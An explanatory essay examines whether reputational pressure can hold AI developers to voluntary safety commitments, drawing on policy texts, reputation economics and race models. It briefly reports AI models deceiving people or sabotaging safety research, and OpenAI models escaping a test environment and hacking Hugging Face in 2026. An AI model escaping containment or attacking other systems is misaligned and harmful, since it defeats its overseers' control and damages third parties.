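# Can Reputation Hold AI Developers to Their Safety Promises?

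## What would it mean for reputation to enforce a safety promise?

AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, are companies that train large AI models and sell access to them. Since 2023 they have published a growing number of statements about what they will or will not do to keep their models from causing serious harm. These statements are safety promises, whether made to a government or written into a company's own policy. Most carry no legal penalty. People who still expect developers to keep them often cite reputation. They argue that a company known for breaking its word would lose business, so it would rather keep its promises. Economists have shown that this reasoning holds only under certain conditions.

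### What developers have promised

In 2023 a group of developers made eight voluntary commitments to the US government, listed in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*. They range from testing models with outside experts to researching social risks. Outsiders can fairly easily check one of them, a promise to publish a report on each significant new public model that includes the safety evaluations the company ran. That promise applies only to models more powerful overall than the company's most advanced existing one, and the companies intended the commitments to last only until regulation covered substantially the same issues.

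A second set followed in May 2024, at a summit in Seoul. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, 16 companies signed, including firms from China and the United Arab Emirates. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations joined later. In the most demanding promise, each signatory agreed to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable and, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below them. Under the full text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company sets the thresholds itself, with input from governments "as appropriate", and judges whether the remaining risk falls below them.

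The Seoul signatories also promised to publish safety frameworks, which are policies that tie a model's dangerous capabilities to particular safeguards. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is one. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, a post from the Paris AI summit of February 2025, lists new or updated frameworks from Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains a typical promise. According to Fortune (2026), it requires a model with high cybersecurity risk to have special safeguards against "going rogue", for example by deceiving people or sabotaging safety research.

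Developers have kept making promises of this kind. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House plan built on independent audits and internal controls. Duball described the plan as a continuation of self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Two months later ten AI companies, not including Google or Meta, backed the "Paris call for AI safety and security". According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, they agreed to allow some independent testing and to shut systems down when things go wrong.

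### Why a broken promise rarely brings a fine

A court can enforce a promise if a law or a contract backs it. Neither backs the pledges to governments. The companies made them voluntarily, and the texts set no penalty for breaking them. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, welcomed the Seoul commitments in the UK government announcement but added that other regulatory measures would have to accompany them. In Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law and technology scholar at the University of Ottawa, predicted that the Paris call would never work without regulators to follow it up.

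The main exception is California's SB 53, a law of September 2025 that covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), such a developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it, and must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. A violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company covered, and only the state's Attorney General can sue. The developer writes its own framework and may change it, but must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that New York and Illinois have since passed their own frontier AI laws. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes California's approach as trusting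 companies to design their own risk practices while giving government bodies the power to check them.

Older, more general laws can also apply to safety promises. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI under its rules on public nuisance and on unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state alleges, among other things, that OpenAI's promises about safety and security were deceptive. The allegations are unproven, and an OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press, in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), that the suit appeared to single the company out over a challenge every major AI lab had identified. Companies can also be sued for negligence. Wildeford points out that courts often judge reasonable care by what similar companies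 do, so a voluntary practice that spreads through an industry can become the standard even for a company that never promised to follow it.

Fines and damages are legal penalties. A reputational penalty is the loss a company suffers because others deal with it less, or on worse terms, after it breaks a promise. A company can suffer both, but of the two, only a reputational penalty can enforce a promise where no law applies.

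### Breach, weakening and safety failure

Discussions of whether developers "keep their promises" often run together three different events. An invented company, Northgate, can supply one of each.

Northgate has promised that outside testers will have every new model for 30 days before release. In March it releases a model after giving them only nine days. The promise is still in force, so this is a breach. In June Northgate rewrites its policy to say that testers will see new models "where time allows". This revision is a weakening of the promise. When Northgate releases another model in July with no outside testing, it does not breach the new policy. In October, thieves use an older Northgate model to break into a hospital's records. Testers had that model for the full 30 days, so the break-in is a safety failure without a breach.

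The distinction matters because a reaction to one of these events is poor evidence of how people would react to the others. If hospitals cancel their contracts in October, they are reacting to harm. A developer that expects this reaction has good reason to prevent break-ins, but it has no added reason to give testers 30 days rather than nine unless it believes the extra three weeks would prevent a break-in. Or suppose that customers would have punished the breach in March if they had known about it, but don't object to the new policy in June. Reputation would then hold Northgate to its current policy without stopping it from weakening that policy each year.

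Real cases are harder to sort. Google's history with military AI is a fairly clear case of weakening. It announced in 2018 that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance and, by Wildeford's account, removed the commitment in 2025, citing competition and a complex geopolitical landscape. Anthropic's 2026 revision of its RSP was also a weakening. OpenAI's release of a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, is harder to classify. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without the safeguards that its framework required at that level of cybersecurity risk. OpenAI told Fortune that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify its intent in the safety report published with the model. Whether the release was a breach depends on which reading is right, and a sceptic might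 call the clarification itself a quiet weakening. That September the Midas Project made a simpler accusation, reported in Forlini's (2026) *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*: OpenAI had not published risk assessments, including for loss of control, that it had committed to publishing.

The most conspicuous safety failure to date came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the attack. California and OpenAI now dispute, among other things, whether the attack also involved broken promises. Until that is resolved, a customer who left OpenAI over the hack might have been punishing the harm, the alleged deception, or both.

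Under the Seoul text, signatories' approaches "may evolve", so long as the signatories explain the changes publicly. A company can therefore weaken its framework and still keep its Seoul promise, but only if it does so openly and gives reasons.

### How reputation could do the enforcing

*The Economics of Trust and Reputation* (Cabral 2005), a primer by an economist at New York University, describes the basic mechanism. A seller can spend money to make a good product or save the money and make a bad one, and buyers cannot tell which they are getting until they have paid. If the two sides meet only once, the seller saves the money. Buyers expect this, so they refuse to pay, and a trade that would have benefited both sides never happens.

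When sales are repeated, buyers can pay a good price for as long as the product works and stop buying when it fails. A seller who cuts corners still saves money today but loses the profit on later sales. If that profit is worth more than the saving, the seller makes the good product every time, even without a court or inspector.

A developer that keeps a safety promise is like a seller that delivers a good product. Suppose a company has promised outside testing, which takes weeks. It could release sooner than its rivals by skipping the testing, but an audience, meaning a group of people the company needs to deal with, would find out and take its business elsewhere or demand better terms. The company foresees this, so it does the testing.

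If the threat of losing reputation works, developers keep their promises and nobody has to penalize them. A record without penalties could therefore mean that developers feared the consequences of breaking their promises, or that there were no consequences to fear. The informative cases are those in which a developer broke a promise and an audience had the chance to respond.

Four conditions follow from the mechanism, and taking away any one of them stops it.

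1. **Breaches are observable.** An audience cannot respond to something it never learns about. Anyone can see that a company has failed to publish a report; few outsiders can see whether it ran the tests properly. Under the Seoul text companies may also withhold information that would increase risk, or that is commercially sensitive out of proportion to its benefit to society. Bad outcomes are an unreliable guide, because a careful company can have an accident and a careless one can be lucky.
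2. **An audience cares.** In Cabral's example the buyer ends up with the faulty product and has every reason to mind. A broken safety promise may instead endanger strangers, while the developer's own customers get a model that works perfectly well.
3. **That audience can punish.** Disapproval costs the company nothing unless it changes someone's dealings. A customer with no acceptable alternative will keep buying, however annoyed.
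4. **The firm values the future.** The company must care more about later business than about the gain from breach, meaning whatever it saves or earns by not keeping the promise. Wildeford describes competition among developers as a prisoner's dilemma in which a firm that cuts corners on safety moves faster and may capture market share. Such pressure raises the gain and makes every promise harder to sustain.

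Meeting all four conditions makes enforcement possible but doesn't guarantee it. Cabral notes that the repeated game has another stable outcome, in which both sides behave as if each meeting were the last. If developers expect no one to react to a breach, and audiences expect developers to break their word, neither side has a reason to change. Wildeford similarly says that AI companies take the reputational stakes of their commitments seriously, but that this depends on governments and the public paying attention.

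### Whose opinion counts

Several audiences can hurt a developer by ending their dealings with it or demanding better terms. Customers can move to a rival's model. Investors can refuse to put in money, or ask for a larger share of the company in return. Business partners, such as the firms that supply a developer with computing power or resell its models, can insist on stricter contracts or end the relationship. Governments also buy AI services and can drop a supplier they no longer trust, though a government fine is a legal penalty rather than a reputational one. Employees can put pressure on a developer too. Google made its 2018 pledge after its own staff protested.

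### Two things called reputation

Economists use the word "reputation" for two mechanisms, which Cabral distinguishes. One concerns what people expect a company *to do*. Buyers trust the seller because they know it would lose their business if it cheated, whatever they think of its character. Even a thoroughly cynical company would keep its promises, as long as the threat stayed credible. Cabral prefers to call this "trust". It is the enforcement mechanism people have in mind when they expect reputation to hold developers to their word.

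The other concerns what people believe about a company. Buyers are unsure whether it is careful or careless, and they revise their opinion as evidence comes in. Suppose a customer is 80 per cent confident that a developer is careful, and thinks that careful developers break a promise in one release out of 20 and careless ones in one out of two. A single breach would cut that confidence to about 29 per cent, while a single kept promise would have raised it only to about 88 per cent. A customer who leaves after the breach does so because the developer now seems more likely to be careless, not to punish it.

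Beliefs of this kind can also discipline a company, though less dependably. In one of Cabral's models, buyers think the seller might be of a kind that never fails. An ordinary seller then works hard to pass for one, and works harder as its reputation grows because it has more to lose. In another, buyers fear that the seller can never succeed. The seller makes an effort until its first success proves them wrong. It then has no reason to keep trying, unless buyers think its type may change over time.

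If breaking a safety promise changes people's beliefs about a developer's type, the damage can spread well beyond that promise. A customer who learns that a developer skipped its outside testing may start to doubt what it says about data security. Weakening a promise or having a safety failure can change beliefs in the same way, even though the developer has broken no promise. The developer may then lose business without anyone having set out to enforce its promises.

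## When does the threat of a lost reputation make keeping a promise pay?

The seller in Cabral's primer stays honest if its profit on later sales is worth more than the money it saves by making a bad product. Simple algebra shows how patient the seller must be.

### The simplest case

Doing the job properly costs the seller e on each sale. If the seller doesn't do it properly, the product never works. Buyers value a working product at 1, and because they compete for it, they pay the full 1 in advance. They trust the seller at first, but after a single failure none of them ever pays again.

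The seller's discount factor, written δ (delta), is the value today of a dollar that arrives next period. If a period is one year and δ is 0.9, a dollar next year is worth 90 cents now and a dollar the year after is worth 81 cents. A firm has a low δ if it is impatient or doubts it will still be in business next year.

An honest seller earns 1 − e in every period, and the whole stream is worth (1 − e)/(1 − δ) today. A cheat earns 1 once and nothing afterwards. Honesty therefore pays if (1 − e)/(1 − δ) is greater than 1, which simplifies to:

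δ > e

Suppose careful work costs half the price and δ is 0.9. Staying honest is worth 5 and cheating is worth 1, so the seller stays honest. If careful work cost 95 per cent of the price, staying honest would be worth only 0.5, and the same seller would cheat.

### Why a firm needs something to lose

Cabral's seller makes a profit of 1 − e on every sale because buyers compete with one another. Suppose instead that many sellers compete until the price falls to e, the cost of doing the job properly. An honest seller then makes no profit, so it loses nothing if its buyers leave, and it can gain e by cheating before they do.

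Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, turned this observation into a theorem. Their model assumes conditions that favor reputation. Buyers share information at no cost, so if a firm cheats one customer, all of them know by the next period and never forget. The firm also cannot reopen in the same industry under a new name. Even under these conditions, a firm stays honest only if it earns quasi-rents (earnings above what its assets and people could make elsewhere) whose present value exceeds the one-time gain from cheating.

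Cabral's example shows how large the quasi-rents have to be. At a price p, with a cost of good work e and a discount factor δ, honesty is worth (p − e)/(1 − δ) to the seller and cheating is worth p, so the price must be at least e/δ. If e is 0.5 and δ is 0.9, that is about 0.56. Buyers then pay roughly 0.06 more than the work costs each period, and the future premiums are together worth 0.5 today, exactly what the seller would save by cheating once. Klein and Leffler compare the premium to "protection money". At a price that only covers costs, the seller would deliver the bad product. Buyers can work this out, so they won't pay that price for a good one.

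Raising the price also makes cheating more lucrative, because a cheat earns the premium too and will try to sell as much as possible before anyone notices. Klein and Leffler show that a high enough price still makes honesty more profitable under most conditions. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, this holds unless the firm could increase its output by more than 20 times its honest sales by cheating.

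High prices ought to attract new competitors and erode the premium. Klein and Leffler argue that the premium survives because firms compete by sinking money into things they cannot resell, such as a brand or a carpet cut to fit one shop. The premium then gives them only a normal return on that spending, but they would lose the return if buyers left. By this reasoning, an AI developer stands to lose the money it spent on its brand, but not the money it spent on a data centre that another company would buy at full price.

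The premium that honesty requires is higher when interest rates are high. It is also higher when buyers communicate badly or buy less often, as customers on three-year contracts do, because a cheat then keeps its customers for longer. The premium does not keep a firm honest if a cheat can start again under a new name. In Cabral's version of that problem, a new firm must spend more than e/δ to establish its name before anyone will trust it. Otherwise it could cheat, close and reappear every year.

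The threat also depends on the prospect of another sale. If everyone knows when the last sale will be, the seller will cheat in it, so nobody will buy. The same reasoning then applies to the sale before it, and so on back to the first. Klein and Leffler point out that this argument requires a known end date. A firm that will eventually close may still find honesty worthwhile if nobody knows when. Even when subjects know when an experiment will end, MacLeod (2006) reports in *Reputations, Relationships and the Enforcement of Incomplete Contracts*, they consistently cooperate at first and begin to defect only near the end.

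### A condition for an AI developer

Outsiders may never learn of a breach, and if they do, only some of them may react. The following condition allows for both possibilities. It is a simplification that combines the results above, and not a published theorem. Reputation deters a breach only if:

gain from breach ≤ d × θ × δπ/(1 − δ)

The symbols have these meanings:

- **d** is the chance that the audience detects the breach.
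- **θ** (theta) is the share of its future business that the firm then loses.
- **π** (pi) is the firm's yearly profit, or strictly its quasi-rents. The final term, δπ/(1 − δ), is the value today of all profits from next year onwards.

Cabral's seller is a special case in which detection is certain and every customer leaves, so that d and θ both equal 1.

Suppose Northgate, the invented developer that promised outside testers 30 days with each new model, makes $10 billion a year in profit and has a discount factor of 0.9, so its future profits are worth $90 billion today. If it cuts the testing short, there is an even chance that outsiders will notice, and if they do, it will lose 5 per cent of its business for good. The expected loss is 0.5 × 0.05 × $90 billion, or $2.25 billion. Northgate therefore keeps its promise if an early release would bring in an extra $1.5 billion, but breaks it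 if the release would bring in $3 billion, even with $90 billion in future profits.

The limit moves a long way when one of the assumptions changes:

| What changes for Northgate | Largest gain that reputation can deter |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $2.25 billion |
| Outsiders are certain to notice (d = 1) | $4.5 billion |
| Outsiders notice two years later | $1.8 billion |
| The discount factor is 0.8 | $1 billion |
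| The lost customers return after two years | $0.43 billion |
| Nobody can detect the breach (d = 0) | Zero |
| Nobody leaves (θ = 0) | Zero |
| There are no quasi-rents to lose (π = 0) | Zero |
| The firm cares only about this year (δ = 0) | Zero |

Because the factors multiply, the threat disappears if any one of them is zero, however large the others are. For example, a developer with large profits and fully informed customers has no reputational reason to keep its promises if none of those customers would act on what they know.

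The condition treats profit as constant, although a growing firm has more to lose. It also treats the gain from breaking a promise as fixed, although a close race with rivals could increase it sharply. Finally, it treats d and θ as unrelated, although a flagrant breach would probably be both easier to notice and harder to forgive.

In *Seller Reputation*, a review of the economics, Bar-Isaac and Tadelis (2008) identify four factors that determine how well reputation works. Three correspond to terms in the condition: how fast buyers learn (d), how much the seller values future dealings (δ), and how sensitive demand is to reputation (θ). The fourth, how uncertain buyers are about the seller, does not appear in the condition because the condition describes a firm whose motives everybody already knows.

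### False alarms and the length of a boycott

The argument so far assumes that only sellers who cheat lose customers. But honest sellers' products sometimes fail too, and a customer may not be able to tell whether the seller cheated or was unlucky. Without the threat of losing buyers, every seller would cheat, but if buyers left forever after any failure, no seller would survive for long. Cabral's solution is for buyers to boycott a seller for a limited time after a failure.

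Suppose an honest firm's product fails with probability a, while a cheating firm's product always fails. Buyers know this and pay 1 − a, the average value of an honest firm's product. After any failure, they stop buying for T periods and then return. Let V be the firm's value while buyers trust it, and W its value at the start of a boycott.

An honest seller earns 1 − a − e today. Next period it still has its buyers' trust with probability 1 − a, and otherwise it faces a boycott:

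V = 1 − a − e + (1 − a)δV + aδW

During the boycott it earns nothing, and then trust returns, so W = δ^T × V.

A cheat saves e but is certain to face a boycott, which makes cheating worth 1 − a + δW. Honesty pays if V is at least that much. Once the common terms cancel, the requirement is:

(1 − a)δ(V − W) ≥ e

The effort e gives the seller a chance of 1 − a of avoiding the boycott, and that chance has to be worth its cost. Solving the equations for V and W and substituting them gives a condition on the length of the boycott:

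δ(1 − δ^T)/(1 − δ^(T+1)) ≥ e/(1 − a)²

Cabral's draft has 1 − a on the right-hand side instead of (1 − a)², which does not follow from the draft's earlier equations. With e at 0.5, δ at 0.9 and a failure rate of 30 per cent, a four-period boycott would keep the seller honest under the printed version, but no boycott would under the corrected one, because the left-hand side can never exceed 0.9 and the right-hand side is 1.02.

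For the same e and δ, the results at other failure rates are:

| Chance that an honest product fails | Shortest boycott that works | Share of time an honest seller spends under boycott | Share of customers who would have to leave for good instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 periods | 0% | 11% |
| 10% | 2 periods | 17% | 18% |
| 20% | 5 periods | 50% | 40% |
| 30% | None works | – | None works |

The last column follows another of Cabral's suggestions, in which a fraction of the buyers leave permanently after each failure and the rest stay. The figures assume that the seller's costs fall along with its sales.

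In the model, a seller that has never cheated is boycotted half the time if its failure rate is 20 per cent. Buyers know the seller is honest, but they boycott it anyway because it would start cheating if they didn't. Above a failure rate of about 25 per cent, boycotts no longer keep the seller honest, because the business is worth so little, even to an honest firm, that the threat of losing it doesn't justify the effort.

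Safety promises are also harder to enforce because skipping a safety test usually doesn't cause a visible failure, as cheating always does in Cabral's model. Suppose that a serious incident happens in 10 per cent of years when Northgate keeps its promise and in 15 per cent when it doesn't. If customers react only to incidents, breaking the promise raises the chance of punishment by just five percentage points. An incident may hurt Northgate badly, but it would face most of that risk even if it kept its promise. In the combined condition, d therefore falls from 0.5 to 0.05, and the limit drops from $2.25 billion to at most $225 million.

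Firms can reduce the problem by promising something easier to check. MacLeod gives the example of a seller whose fruit arrives damaged because the truck's cooling broke down. If the two sides have agreed on a lower price for damaged fruit, the seller's reputation depends on whether she honours that price, which the buyer can easily tell, rather than on the state of the fruit. A developer might similarly promise to publish a full account of any serious incident. Once an incident was public, everyone could see whether the account had appeared.

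### Who will carry out the boycott?

In the repeated game's other stable outcome, or equilibrium, trust fails simply because nobody expects it. The threat of a boycott also depends on shared expectations. Buyers must agree on what counts as a breach, and each must expect the others to respond.

Cabral's buyers lose nothing by carrying out their threat to stop paying, because after a failure they expect the seller's products to be useless. But a developer can break many safety promises without making its product work any worse for the customer. Suppose a hospital gets $1 million a year more value from Northgate's model than from the best alternative. The hospital would give up that value by leaving, and its departure would barely affect Northgate. If every customer reasons this way and waits for others to leave, θ is zero even if they are all angry.

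Northgate can also offer the hospital a discount to stay. MacLeod points out that after a breach, both sides would usually do better by carrying on. But if the firm expects its customers to reason this way, their threat to leave will not deter it from breaking its word. MacLeod argues that the threat remains credible when one side would do equally well by continuing or leaving. A buyer in that position can treat any discount from a firm that has broken its word as "too good to be true" and refuse it.

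The requirement that customers lose little by leaving is in tension with Klein and Leffler's theorem, which requires the firm to earn quasi-rents it would be afraid to lose. Customers lose little by leaving when rivals offer something almost as good, but strong rivals also reduce those quasi-rents. Both requirements can be met if the firm charges nearly everything its product is worth to the customer, because the firm then earns a large quasi-rent while the customer is barely better off than without the product. A developer that keeps its prices low to win market share gives its customers more to lose by leaving.

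Other research gives some reason to think people will punish even when in theory they shouldn't. MacLeod cites experiments by Fehr, Gächter and Kirchsteiger in which people retaliated against trading partners who cheated, but the people who retaliated were themselves the victims of the cheating.

It also helps if members of an audience tell each other what they know. According to *Giving Gossips Their Due*, Kandori showed in 1992 that cooperation can survive even among people who never deal with the same partner twice, as long as they share their information voluntarily. The article also describes an experiment by Bolton and colleagues in which accurate information about sellers made buyers more trusting and sellers more trustworthy, though it worked less well than repeated dealings with the same partner. Shared information increases the number of people who could react to a breach, but it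 doesn't make reacting less burdensome for each of them.

Access to the courts can also weaken the threat. If two companies could cheaply replace a failed informal arrangement with an enforceable contract, neither would lose much by letting the arrangement fail. MacLeod notes that cheap legal enforcement can destroy informal agreements that both sides would have preferred, although in other cases legal and informal enforcement support each other.

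### When buyers are unsure what kind of firm they face

Everyone in these models knows that the firm is out for profit. A little doubt about this can make reputation considerably stronger. Mailath and Samuelson (2013) illustrate this in *Reputations in Repeated Games* with a firm that chooses between high and low effort and a series of customers who each choose between a customised and a standard product. A customer does better with the customised product only if the chance of high effort is above one half. The firm earns 2 per period if it chooses high effort and customers buy the customised product, and 1 if it chooses low effort and they buy the standard one. When customers know the firm's motives, a patient firm could average anything between 1 and 2 per period, depending on what everyone expects.

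Now suppose customers think there is a 1 per cent chance that the firm is dependable, meaning that it always makes a high effort. An ordinary firm can imitate a dependable one. Customers buy the standard product only if they think high effort is no more than 50 per cent likely, so if they then see high effort, they at least double their estimate that the firm is dependable. After six such surprises the estimate has risen from 1 per cent to at least 64 per cent, and they buy the customised product from then on. Since the firm can always choose to imitate, with a discount factor of 0.99 it averages at least 1.88 in any equilibrium, even if it earns nothing during the six surprises. With a discount factor of 0.9 the guaranteed average is only 1.06, hardly better than the outcome without trust.

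If a firm is patient, then, even a slight chance that it has real integrity rules out the equilibrium in which nobody ever trusts it. A developer could win over cynical customers by keeping its promises for long enough. Mailath and Samuelson also describe several situations in which this fails.

A problem arises when customers can choose to buy nothing. The firm in the example always has a customer who can observe its effort, whichever product she buys. But if sceptical customers don't buy, they can't observe it, and a firm with excellent intentions may never be able to show them. An AI developer would have the same problem if no outsider examined its safety work.

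Reputations also wear out when customers see only imperfect evidence of what the firm does. If an ordinary firm keeps passing for a dependable one, its customers eventually become so confident that a bad result would not change their behaviour. The firm notices this and starts to cut corners, and customers eventually learn from its results that it is ordinary. A patient firm may still make large profits from its reputation in the meantime, but a long record of trustworthy behaviour does not guarantee that the behaviour will continue.

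A firm's incentive to protect its reputation also depends on the kind of news that reaches customers. Mailath and Samuelson describe work by Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn on firms that must keep investing to maintain quality. If customers learn about quality only through breakdowns, a firm with a good reputation may invest to protect it, but may stop investing altogether once a breakdown has ruined it. News about AI safety is mostly about things going wrong, so punishment after a serious incident could leave a developer with less reason to be careful than before.

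In a model by Ely and Välimäki, concern for reputation does harm. An expert, such as a doctor, sometimes has to recommend a drastic treatment. Bad doctors recommend it to everyone. A good doctor who has recently had several patients who really needed it starts to look like a bad one, and is tempted to prescribe something milder to protect her reputation. Patients foresee this and stay away. If the doctor cares enough about her future, she gets no patients, even though she and they want the same thing. A developer that honestly reports many faults in its models might be similarly tempted to report fewer, if customers cannot distinguish it from a developer whose models are unusually faulty.

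### Promises between rivals in a race

Customers could punish a breach, and rivals might too, since each has an interest in keeping the others from gaining speed by cutting corners. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) modelled this possibility in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*.

In the model, two teams race to build a powerful AI technology. In each round, a team either follows safety precautions, which costs money, or ignores them, which costs nothing and makes it faster. In the main example, an unsafe team moves 1.5 times as fast as a safe one. The teams divide a small income from each round according to their speed, and the first to finish wins a prize worth far more than the income from all the rounds together. A team that ignored safety may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has gained.

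The outcome depends on the probability of that disaster. At a speed of 1.5, the teams earn more in total by ignoring safety if the risk is below about 33 per cent, and by being safe if it is higher. But without promises or punishment, safe behaviour takes over only when the risk is above about 78 per cent. When the risk is between those figures, both teams would be better off if both were careful, but each is tempted not to be.

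Han and colleagues then let teams promise to be safe before the race begins. A promise takes effect only if both teams make it. They considered five strategies:

- **Honest risk-takers** make no promise and ignore safety.
- **Cheats** promise to be safe and ignore safety anyway.
- **Independent safe teams** make no promise but follow the precautions.
- **Promise-keepers** are safe if the other team also promises, and otherwise ignore safety. They never punish anyone.
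- **Enforcers** behave like promise-keepers, but also punish a partner that breaks its promise.

Punishment slows the cheat, and inflicting it also slows the enforcer somewhat. The promise-keepers raise the same problem as the hesitant hospital, because they benefit from punishment but leave others to inflict it. In a second version, an outside institution replaces the enforcers and punishes the cheats.

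Han and colleagues used an evolutionary model in which 100 players tend to copy whichever strategies are doing well and occasionally try something new. The players don't calculate the value of future business. The researchers computed how often each strategy would prevail in the long run.

Honest risk-takers prevailed at low risk, enforcers in the lower part of the dilemma range, and independent safe teams at risks above that. Enforcers did well because their promise was conditional. If a rival refused to promise, they ignored safety too, so the rival gained no lead by refusing. When punishment slowed the enforcer as much as the cheat, some cheats survived. Han and colleagues concluded that such agreements need an effective way to punish violators, and suggested that damaging their public reputation could be one.

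They compared these results with those in a world where teams could make no promises and punishment applied to all unsafe behaviour. When punishment was effective and took little from the punisher, it suppressed risk-taking even where the risk was low and teams would have earned more without precautions. When it took a lot from the punisher, unsafe behaviour persisted through much of the dilemma range. Promises improved on both outcomes because only teams that had made them could be punished. Results were similar when an institution did the punishing.

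The argument for leaving honest risk-takers unpunished depends on how the model counts damage. In the model, a disaster wipes out the gains of the team that took the risk and harms no one else. If it also harmed the public, safety would be worth having at lower levels of risk, and a developer that openly declined to make a promise could do great damage without facing any sanction. Teams in the model also can't revise their promises partway through the race, so the results apply to broken promises and much less to weakened ones.

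Han and colleagues also assume that detection is perfect, so d is 1 and there are no false alarms. Each team sees whether the other was safe in the previous round, and an enforcer never misses a violation or punishes an innocent partner. If teams noticed only half of all violations, the effect would probably be similar to halving the severity of the sanction. Han and colleagues tried a sanction half as severe in the version with an institution, and it was less successful at preventing unsafe behaviour in the dilemma range.

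## Can outsiders tell when a safety promise has been weakened or broken?

People who follow real AI developers see far less than the teams in Han and colleagues' model, because they mostly rely on what the developers publish. Their chance of noticing a broken promise therefore depends on the kind of promise.

### What 16 companies disclosed

The broadest check so far covers the eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies that had signed by the end of 2024. They broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. One asks whether a company invites outside experts to attack its models and look for weaknesses. Another asks whether it limits access to a model's weights to the staff who need them. (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone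 who copies them can run the model.)

For each question, Wang and colleagues searched the documents the company itself had published by 31 December 2024. They gave a point if those documents showed that the company had done what it promised. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on about 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest.

OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent of the points, and Apple lowest, with 13 per cent. The average was 52 per cent overall but only 17 per cent for the security of model weights, where 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. One table in a preprint of the paper implies a 23 per cent average for model weights instead, because it shows Palantir with full marks while the text lists it among the companies that scored zero.

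A zero does not show that a company broke its promise. Wang and colleagues used no leaks, press reports or outside analysis, so a company that secured its weights perfectly but kept quiet about it would also score zero. It might have good reason to keep quiet, since describing its defences in detail could help a thief.

A point is weak evidence too. The researchers used the companies' own documents and gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct conflicted with them. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Companies that make no audio or visual models automatically passed the questions on watermarking, which helped raise the average score on those questions to 92 per cent.

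A company's silence is stronger evidence of a broken promise when the promise was to publish safety evaluations of significant new models. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues point out the market encourages anyway. Only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) reported safety evaluations. Some of the other 11 may have broken their promise, but it covered only models more powerful than a company's previous best, so a reader would have to check whether a company had released such a model before calling its silence a breach.

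Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish verifiable evidence of how they meet each commitment, for instance in a report six months after signing. They praise Anthropic for a web page that lists its commitments next to what it has done about each.

### From reports to pauses

A promise to publish is the easiest kind to check. In the spring of 2025, Google DeepMind went weeks without a safety report for its flagship model, then published one with little detail, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025), an article in a newsletter about AI. Outsiders could measure the delay themselves. They may disagree about whether such a thin report fulfils the promise, but they can all judge the same document.

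A promise to test a model before release is harder to check, because outsiders rarely see the tests. Obsolete cites a Financial Times report from April 2025 that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. That would be a breach only if OpenAI had promised to test for a particular length of time, since a company could keep a promise simply to "test" with much shorter tests.

Surveys of developers help outsiders a little. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, asked developers whether they had commissioned outside tests, and *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) records their answers. OpenAI named the American and British AI safety institutes and several private groups, which could contradict its claim if it were false. Another developer declined to identify the organisations involved, so outsiders cannot check its answer with them.

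Outsiders can check very little about the security of model weights. They might learn of a failure if stolen weights appeared online, but a competent thief would keep them private. A company could leave its weights badly protected for years without any visible consequence, so d, the chance of detection in the condition for deterrence, is close to zero.

A promise to pause if safeguards fall short is also hard to check, because it takes effect only when a model becomes dangerous enough, and the developer runs the tests that decide this. If no pause follows, outsiders cannot tell whether the model was safe enough or the company ignored its own rule. The company itself may not know whether the model was safe enough. In a post introducing a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic admitted that its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue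 strongly that the risk was low (Anthropic, 2026). But the tests could not show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

### The promise to define the next safety level

Anthropic has revised that policy several times, and two of the revisions show how visible a weakening can be. The original policy, from September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, with stricter safeguards at each higher level. Anthropic defined levels 2 and 3 immediately and wrote that it would "commit to define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". That promise required the company to set the next rules before it had a finished model it was eager to sell.

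In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards. Obsolete reported the same day that the company's current policy, updated earlier that month, still contained no public definition of ASL-4. Obsolete accused Anthropic of retreating from one of its earliest promises.

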